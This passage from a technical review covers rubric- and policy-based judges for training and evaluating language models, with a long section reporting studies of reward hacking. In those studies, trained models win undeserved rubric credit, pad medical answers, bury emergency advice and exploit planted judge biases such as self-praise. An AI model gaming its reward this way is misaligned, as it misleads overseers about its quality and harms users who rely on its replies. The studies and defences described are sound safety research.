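| Class-RAG: fine-tuned model with retrieved examples | 78.6% | 66.1% |
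| CaseLaw with relabelled cases | 83.9% | 82.8% |

CaseLaw's performance barely dropped, which is good evidence that relabelling works. The comparison with the other methods is much less convincing because the few-shot judge kept its outdated labels by design, so it was bound to do worse on the posts whose labels changed.

The fine-tuned model also seems to have still been applying the old policy. If a fifth of its correct verdicts had become wrong, its average would have dropped to about 61%, or a little higher if some of its old errors had become right. Its actual average was 65.6%. The paper doesn't report retraining the model on the revised labels, which would be the natural way to update it and might have restored most of its accuracy.

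The zero-shot judge matters most for choosing between rules and cases, but it missed half of the correct labels even under the original policy. The researchers used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the policy information given to the model included the text of the new exemptions. They also used Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other large models to test the extraction step, but didn't try any of them as judges that read the rules. A strong model with the complete revised policy might do much better than 46.1%. All four authors are affiliated with Xiaohongshu, so an independent comparison would be especially useful.

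The results also leave out the work of relabelling. If a policy change affects one label in five in a library of 40,000 cases, about 8,000 labels need correcting. At a minute each, that takes roughly 133 hours, plus the time moderators spend checking cases that need no change. Lu and colleagues propose finding the affected cases by searching for similar posts and keywords, then having moderators check the results. But for the experiment, annotators had already recorded whether an exemption applied to each of the 50,000 posts, so the test doesn't show how many affected cases a search would miss or how much that would reduce accuracy. The revised labels could also be used to retrain a classifier, so the method reduces computing and redeployment more than it reduces the need for human judgment.

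Adding an exemption to a written policy takes only a sentence, but the judge may not apply it properly. In Bagaria and colleagues' reversed-criterion test, the small judge often failed to apply the reversed criterion. A judge may also apply an exemption more widely or narrowly than its writer intended, and a few newly decided cases would help show its limits.

A team that uses both formats can change the rule immediately and relabel the precedents over the following weeks. Meanwhile, the judge will see a new rule that allows a reply alongside old decisions that forbid it. Mazzoni and Failla leave for future work the question of when a judge should rely on retrieved cases and when on the written policy. Until someone has tested this, it is safer not to retrieve cases that the new rule might affect unless a moderator has checked them.

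## Rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning

Instead of only checking a model's replies afterwards, a judge can help train the model to comply with a policy by supplying the reward.

### One training step

Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. One training step works like this:

1. The trained model writes several replies to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
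2. The training judge checks each reply against the rubric's criteria.
3. Software combines the verdicts into one reward per reply.
4. Software compares each reward with the others in the group.
5. An update makes the better replies more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

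In one version of the dosing rubric, the third criterion is "Does not tell this user how much to take", and the three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 4 points. The reward is the share of those 12 points that a reply earns.

| Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States the usual dose and warns about the daily maximum | 12/12 = 1.00 | +1.41 |
| States the usual dose | 9/12 = 0.75 | +0.47 |
| States the usual dose and tells the user to take 400 mg | 5/12 = 0.42 | −0.78 |
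| Refuses to answer | 4/12 = 0.33 | −1.09 |

The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.2668, so the first reply's advantage is 0.375 / 0.2668 = 1.41. GRPO applies this advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) in the reply. GRPO also limits how far one update can change each token's probability, and many versions penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point.

Only score differences within the group count, so a judge that scored all four replies 0.2 lower would produce the same advantages. The severe grading that Rao and Callison-Burch found is therefore less of a problem in training than when a policy sets a pass mark, and correcting it with an affine map fitted to graded examples would change nothing. A judge still does harm if it ranks replies in the wrong order or grades only some kinds of reply severely.

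Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Suppose a group contains the reply that breaks the dosing rule and three refusals. The rule-breaking reply's reward is only one point in 12 higher than each refusal's, but it gets an advantage of +1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58. The update pushes the model towards breaking the rule more strongly than it pushed towards the best reply in the first group.

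If all the replies in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens with a reward that is either 0 or 1. If each of *G* replies succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is:

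p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model succeeds on a hard prompt 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight replies in a group fail and get the same reward. A rubric with several criteria gives partial credit, so ties are less common. In one experiment that trained a model to rewrite search queries, a 0-or-1 reward varied within only 6.5% of groups, while a reward that combined a rubric with an automatic measure of search quality varied within 44%. The model still learned nothing from the other 56%, because every reply in those groups got the same reward.

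*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) describes a similar problem with rewards based only on the final answer. It also reports that a reward that relied heavily on the judge's own preferences made training unstable, while separate yes-or-no criteria gave a steadier signal.

### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and separately on about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each medical question and o3-mini wrote one for each science question, both working from a reference answer. The models were told to write 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, and the average was 7.5. Each criterion was classed as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake.

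One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. An essential criterion requires the reply to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and an important one requires it to explain why doctors correct the acidosis only partly at first.

For each prompt, the model being trained wrote 16 replies, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The researchers tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and software calculates the weighted share of criteria met. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the reply one score from 1 to 10.

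Implicit aggregation worked better overall. It improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% in relative terms and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 7%, compared with a judge that rated replies from 1 to 10 without a rubric. GPQA-Diamond consists of hard multiple-choice science questions, so the second gain was measured without a rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights are hard to tune. The wording of the pitfalls may be another reason. The explicit rule gives pitfalls a positive weight, and Gunjal and colleagues say they describe good behaviour. But the pitfall in their bicarbonate example begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes a fault. If the judge saw criteria like this unchanged, the explicit rule would have rewarded replies for leaving out a safety warning. The rubrics that Dhole and Agichtein's model wrote had a similar sign error.

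A drawback of implicit aggregation for policy compliance is that the judge decides how to weigh the criteria against each other, so a developer can't tell from a score of 7 whether the reply was useful but broke a rule.

### Written criteria and worked answers

Another experiment compared several kinds of guidance for the judge. The researchers trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

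| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers, with no judge | 20.4% |
| Judge rates the reply directly | 23.9% |
| Judge rates the reply against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a model-written rubric, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a model-written rubric, made with reference answers | 35.9% |

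Giving the judge either a written rubric or a worked answer raised the score by about 8 points over direct rating. Gunjal and colleagues say that even the weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points and they report no significance test. They also report both 35.9% and 37.2% for what seems to be the same setup, in which o3-mini wrote rubrics from reference answers. Differences of about a point, including the one between human-written and model-written rubrics, therefore mean little.

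The 4.2-point gap between 31.7% and 35.9% is more informative because both methods used reference answers. A reference answer was more useful after a model had turned it into criteria than when the judge saw it whole, probably because the criteria specify which parts of the answer matter. A judge comparing a reply with the full bicarbonate answer has to infer that the dose is essential and the comment on the patient's base deficit is optional.

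None of this compares rubrics with graded examples, because a reference answer has no grade. A fair test would need another judge that was given graded replies, ideally including borderline ones.

The evaluation also favours rubrics somewhat. HealthBench scores replies with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so the trained model could have scored higher by learning that judge's preferences. The available human assessments are more reassuring. Experts in Goel and colleagues' study of research plans saw an improvement after rubric training.

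Other experiments in the paper suggest that what a rubric covers matters more than how its criteria are weighted. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Like that fixed list, a written policy applies the same rules to every prompt, so a developer may need to spell out what those rules require in each case.

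The benefit also depended on the judge. Rubrics raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with Qwen-7B as the training judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with Qwen-14B.

### Checklists and learned reward models

Reward models, which learn from people's choices between replies, allow a closer comparison with human judgments. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, against checklists of yes-or-no requirements.

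A language model wrote each checklist by comparing replies of varying quality to the same instruction and listing the ways they could fail. Qwen2.5-72B then scored each reply 25 times on each requirement, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. When a program could test a requirement, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score.

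They used the scores to choose a better and a worse reply to each prompt, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with direct preference optimization. They also chose pairs in the same way using the reward models and using Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist. The comparison with Qwen2.5-72B shows how much of any gain comes from the checklist and how much from having a large judge.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Qwen judge, no checklist | Checklist |
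|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench, requirements met | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| IFEval, strict scoring of whole prompts | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a reply meets stated requirements. The checklist did best on all three, though on IFEval it barely improved on the untrained model. The last two measure how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a competitor's, and Skywork did best on both. The title's claim is therefore too broad. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), also overstates the result when it cites this paper as evidence that checklists consistently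 outperform reward models.

Policy compliance looks more like the first three benchmarks, which is encouraging for rubrics. But the reward models were trained on general preferences, not on verdicts about these constraints, so we can infer little from the result about how a reward model trained on graded examples of one policy would perform. Some of the checklist's advantage also came from the programs. Without them, the FollowBench score was 73.8.

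On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the reply that people preferred, checklist scores were right on 71.4% of safety cases, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training. Much of the gap is probably because the checklists are based on the user's request. If a user asks how much ibuprofen to take, a checklist may well require the reply to name an amount, which the dosing rule forbids. A rubric for checking compliance with a policy therefore has to be based on that policy.

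The RewardBench results also show that agreement with people is an imperfect guide to choosing a judge for training. Both reward models predicted people's choices better than the checklists did in most categories, but the models trained with them were worse at following constraints than those trained with checklists.

### Rubrics fitted to human judgments

Some newer methods use human judgments to improve the rubric itself. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a general guideline for writing rubrics. A language model edits the guideline, and the researchers keep the edits that help a judge match people's choices on about 2,000 pairs of replies. The model receives only the overall accuracy, not the pairs, which makes it harder to fit the guideline to the quirks of single cases.

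During training, the judge, an unmodified Qwen3-235B model, compares each reply with one picked at random from the group. It identifies how the two differ, writes weighted criteria about those differences, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. For example, a reply that is much better at not recommending a dose (weight 4, score 2) but slightly worse on warnings (weight 3, score −1) gets a weighted average of (4 × 2 − 3 × 1) / 7 = 0.71.

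Jia and colleagues report that training improved when they replaced a reward model with this system. But their criteria change from pair to pair, so two replies to the same prompt may be judged by different standards. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instead fixes one rubric per prompt before training, so every reply in the group is scored on the same scale. The fixed rubric seems safer for training a policy, because a judge that writes new criteria for each pair could leave out the rule that matters.

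*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains the judge and the rubric writer to match human preferences before using their scores as rewards. This makes the judge partly a learned reward model, so the written criteria no longer fully explain its verdicts.

Bansal and colleagues developed their rubric from graded examples. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, then checked the judge's scores against human grades they had held back. Training with the combined reward improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7% compared with training on 0-or-1 rewards.

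That is a small number of grades for a reward that can score any number of new queries. But the reward also included the automatic search measure, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the experts' criteria. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, designed the method for finance but ran this test on general-knowledge questions.

### Training for policy compliance

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues at OpenAI compared written rules with human feedback for safety training. They divided the desired behaviour into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains an apology" or "judges the user". Their rules specify which statements should be true for each type of request. A harmful request might call for a short refusal without a lecture, and a harmless one for a full answer.

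A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a reply. A linear formula combined these probabilities into a score, which the researchers added to a helpfulness reward model's score. They fitted the formula's weights so that invented replies ranked in the order the rules required. The trained model scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that balances safety against needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback.

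This result supports using written rules for policy compliance, though the test measured behaviour defined by the same team's rules. The rules were also easier to update, since people didn't have to compare thousands of replies again to change the desired style of refusal. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites the study as evidence that natural-language rules can serve directly as rewards.

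Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI also published in 2024, gives the safety policy to the trained model as well as to the judge. A model first writes reasoning and replies with the relevant policy in its prompt, and a judge that has the policy selects the good ones. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores new replies against the policy. It doesn't see the model's reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to hide its real motives.

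A model trained with a judge that reads a policy also learns that judge's interpretation of the policy. The three judges that Zhang and colleagues tested often disagreed over OpenAI's Model Spec, so training with a different one could produce noticeably different behaviour from the same document.

Later publications continue this approach. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight judges that read any policy a developer supplies and return a verdict with reasoning. These judges adapt easily to new rules, but OpenAI noted that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still be more accurate. Anthropic said in January 2026 that its Claude models use the company's constitution to create training data, including rankings of possible replies.

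The reward depends on how the criteria are combined as well as on how the judge reads them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the whole reward to zero if a reply fails an essential criterion, so points on other criteria can't make up for the failure. In the dosing example, this rule fixes the group with one violation and three refusals. If not telling the user what to take is an essential criterion, the violation's advantage changes from +1.73 to −1.73.

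But the refusals now get +0.58 each, so training on this group teaches the model to refuse. If "States the usual adult dose" were also essential, all four replies would get a reward of zero and the model would learn nothing. The developer still needs some good replies in the group, and may have to fine-tune the model on examples of good replies first.

Yu and colleagues also used programs to check criteria with definite answers. A language model extracts a value from the reply, and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it. A judge handles only the remaining criteria. In the dosing rubric, a program could check that a stated dose falls between 200 and 400 mg.

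They tested the method on questions about images. It raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer, depending on the training data. For both methods, they reported the model version that scored best on those benchmarks, so both sets of scores are probably a little high.

### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before training covers the mistakes its author expected. As training proceeds, the improving model stops making some of these mistakes and may start making others. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of replies and identifying what distinguishes them. The rationale is that a reply's true quality depends on many criteria, some of them unwritten, and a reward that omits any of them will be wrong for some replies.

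For example, a model trained on the dosing rubric might stop giving direct instructions but start remarking that adults of the user's size find 400 mg works better. Comparing this reply with one that only states the usual range would show the developer the steering, and the developer could add a criterion against it. GRPO can handle the change as long as the judge scores all the replies in a group with the same rubric. But average rewards from before and after the change can't be compared, because a drop might come from the stricter rubric rather than a worse model.

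In some systems, the model's outputs are also used to change the rubric or the judge. Shan and Shao warn that this can create feedback loops and make the criteria drift. A model and a judge that develop together could converge on a standard that is too easy to satisfy. When a rubric is based on a set of written rules, the people responsible for those rules should approve each new criterion, since adding one can amount to changing the rules.

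### Rewards for single steps

An ordinary rubric reward applies equally to every part of a reply. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this rewards wrong steps or penalizes correct ones in mathematics. They had a judge assess every step in about 1,000 solutions. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have received a positive reward. In solutions with an incorrect final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would have been penalized.

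Their method asks the judge to say which step each criterion applies to. The rubric rewards standard good reasoning and unusually good ideas and penalizes known errors. Software compares each step's score with the scores for the same step number in the other solutions, then adds the result to the advantage from the final answer:

advantage of a token = advantage from the final answer + rubric advantage of its step

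To create the rubrics, GPT-5 wrote several solutions to each problem, software sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and GPT-5 then described how the solutions with right answers differed from those with wrong ones. No person graded the solutions, so they aren't graded examples in this report's sense, but the procedure is close to writing a rubric from human grades.

Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult school competition, the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. One weakness is that comparing steps by number is only approximate, because the third step of one solution may do something quite different from the third step of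 another.

The same idea could help with compliance. When a reply gives the usual dose and then tells the user to take 400 mg, an ordinary reward lowers the probability of both sentences, although only the second breaks the rule. If the judge could mark the sentence that breaks the rule, the model could be penalized for that sentence and keep the useful one. Xie and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, where steps are easier to separate than in conversation. In the borderline dosing reply, for example, the usual range is harmless alone and becomes part of a recommendation only because of the remark after it.

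## How trained models exploit rubric rewards

During reinforcement learning, a trained model's score can keep rising while its replies stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Rubric rewards can fail in two ways. First, the training judge may credit a criterion that the reply doesn't meet. For example, it might accept "be careful with painkillers" in a reply to the ibuprofen question as a warning against exceeding the daily maximum. A better judge fixes this problem. Second, the rubric may omit something that matters, and then even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can give full marks to a flawed reply. Such a reply could state the usual dose, give the warning, and avoid telling the user what to take, but surround all this with ten paragraphs of doubtful advice about headaches.

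### Criteria credited by mistake

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same replies against the same rubrics, so any gap between the two scores came from differences between the judges.

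On replies from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini matched it on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its errors mostly favoured the model. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts were wrong passes and 4.4% were wrong fails.

To track exploitation during training, the researchers defined an exploitation rate, the share of newly gained credit that the panel considers undeserved. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge failed it at one checkpoint and passes it at the next, 25 training steps later.

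exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge has just started to credit two criteria, "States the usual adult dose" (weight 5) and "Warns against exceeding the daily maximum" (weight 3), and the whole panel rejects the credit for the warning. The rate is 3 / (5 + 3) = 0.375.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
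|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The rate might have risen somewhat anyway with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, because random judging errors account for more of the new credit once real improvements run out. But random errors wouldn't explain why GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the panel's levelled off. HealthBench scores from a separate grader, GPT-4.1, also fit the researchers' account. They rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. They reached 0.316 with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Exploitation grew in the same way in trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, though the researchers ran each setting only once.

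The panel can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they don't count a credit as wrong if even one panel member accepts it, but this assumes that the unanimous rejections are right. In their comparison with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro F1 of about 80 in both subjects, the same as the panel members, so some of the credits it gave and the panel rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini agreed less with the experts, with a macro F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

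The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types. The examples in the table apply each type to the dosing question.

| What the judge accepted | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the dose and the time between doses, and the reply gives only the dose |
| Something implied but not stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning about the daily maximum, and the reply says to follow the label |
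| A related point | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the same warning, and the reply warns against taking ibuprofen on an empty stomach |

GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors, in almost the same proportions. The grading prompt already required both judges to fail a criterion unless the reply met every part of it, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to help much, but splitting compound criteria might.

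Running the panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper sign that training should stop. They had the trained model write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable it found the same replies without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write such replies unprompted. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. GPT-4o-mini's own scores were still at or near their highest when training ended, so they didn't show that the panel's score had peaked.

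### What the rubric leaves out

To study the second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table shows their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

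| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics give 90.2% of their weight to things a reply should contain and only 8.6% to being correct or avoiding faults. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose with the total number of claims. The researchers note that these are correlations and that they didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the decline.

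The verdicts without rubrics aren't ground truth either. The judges had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate reply to a long list with several errors, which steered them against the trained model's style. No people compared the replies, unlike in Goel and colleagues' study, where experts compared them and saw an improvement.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine, with three runs per method, but did not find it in every subject. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics, then had two judges, who were not shown a rubric, compare its replies with those the model gave before this training.

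| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6 Luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The science row is a good reason not to rely on one judge's preference as the true measure of quality.

The medical replies also did worse on physician-written HealthBench criteria that were not part of training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. The score on these criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while the ordinary HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. In one reply, the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters of other material.

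The researchers blame the weighted sum, because a reply can make up for missing the key decision by meeting several easier criteria. They tested this by editing 300 of the untrained model's replies and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer could run this test on any rubric before training.

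Their remedy, ProRubric, groups criteria and gives credit for a group only if the reply meets every criterion in it. In the dosing rubric, stating the usual dose (weight 5) and not telling this user what to take (weight 4) could form one group worth 9 points. A reply that states the dose, gives the warning and then tells the user to take 400 mg would score 3/12 instead of 8/12. It would still score higher than a refusal, which would now score 0.

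Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the replies by 42% recovered almost none of it. ProRubric also gives each group a clause describing a failure that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for ordinary rubric training and 54.1 for the untrained model.

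### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a trained model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that adds a known bias to the reward:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the reply has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

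The clean score comes from an ordinary judge. That judge has its own biases, but the planted bias is separate, so the researchers could see when the trained model began to gain from it. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks with four planted preferences, for particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format and self-praise. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking. The runs with blessing phrases in instruction following and the fixed format in health did not, possibly because such replies were too rare for the model to come across.

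| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common among good replies than among other replies in the first 60 steps. On both tasks, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher, probably because training on good replies also made the feature more common. There were only six runs, but they suggest a risk for the dosing rule. Compliant replies often tell the user to ask a pharmacist, so a judge that overvalues this advice could soon be rewarding it in replies that also recommend a dose.

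Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most harm. The health model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs to find when hacking starts. Without access to the clean scores, its best version was off by 20 steps on average.

### Changing the rubric to resist exploitation

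Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that no single shortcut earns a reward every time. All replies to the same prompt get the same reduced rubric, which keeps their rewards comparable:

reward = weight of kept criteria that the reply meets / weight of all kept criteria

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on other benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model trained without dropout peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

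| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the largest science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5 would have helped more. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, because a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion can otherwise keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies did worse than changing nothing.

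The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it would leave the three-criterion dosing rubric unchanged. With a longer rubric, the developer should probably exempt the rule itself, "Does not tell this user how much to take", from dropout, because a step that drops it can reward replies that break the rule. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

RubricArmor, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looks for missing criteria before training starts:

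1. An attacker model writes a bad reply that is meant to satisfy the whole rubric.
2. A judge checks that the reply gets full marks, and a separate model confirms that it has a serious defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The software keeps the revision if the bad reply now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a reply correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, and the repaired one also catches the wrong continent.

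The repaired rubrics picked the better of two replies 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote directly. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing a reply, accuracy was 71.7%. Models trained on the repaired rubrics scored highest in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics, and they kept their lead when the benchmarks adjusted for length and style. This is indirect evidence of less hacking, since the researchers didn't measure exploitation during training.

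For policy compliance, the attacker's replies could also be useful borderline cases for people to grade. An attack on the dosing rubric might well produce the remark about adults of the user's size. The policy's owner should then decide whether that remark breaks the rule, because a model makes that decision in RubricArmor.

### Rubrics and learned reward models

Researchers had already seen this pattern in learned reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the large model's scores for the language model's outputs rose and then fell. Yang and colleagues found the same curve when they trained on rubric rewards and scored the outputs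 with a stronger judge instead of a large reward model.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why errors in scoring the best replies do the most damage. When training penalizes drift from the starting model, the ideal trained model gives each reply its original probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. When β is small, the penalty is weak and the replies with the highest rewards dominate.

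Suppose the true quality of the starting model's replies is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.02. With a perfect reward, the formula gives the trained model a 98.0% win rate against the starting model. If the reward reverses the order of the best tenth of replies, the win rate drops to 91.9%. If it reverses the order of the other nine tenths instead, the win rate drops only to 97.4%.

The researchers therefore refined their rubrics by having a model compare strong replies and add criteria that separated them. On health questions, this raised the trained model's win rate against a fixed competitor from 21.7% to 34.4% and reduced overoptimization in longer runs. The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to pick the winners, to rule out differences in taste between the two roles, but the results don't show whether people would agree with its picks.

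The medical results count against the stronger claim in the survey by Chen and colleagues, that separate criteria alone protect a rubric against reward hacking. Because the scores were added in a weighted sum, models could leave out the key advice and make up the points on easier criteria. Separate criteria do make it easier to see what went wrong, as the sorting of wrong credits showed.

These results don't establish whether rubrics or reward models hold up better under optimization. The main experiments in *Chasing the Tail* compare rubrics with other rubrics. Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with reward models, but they trained on fixed pairs of replies and measured final benchmark scores, not what happens as optimization continues. A fair test would be to train a reward model on human comparisons, write a rubric from the same comparisons, and optimize copies of the same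 model against each. People would then grade replies from both runs at equal distances from the starting model.

### Graded examples in the training judge's prompt

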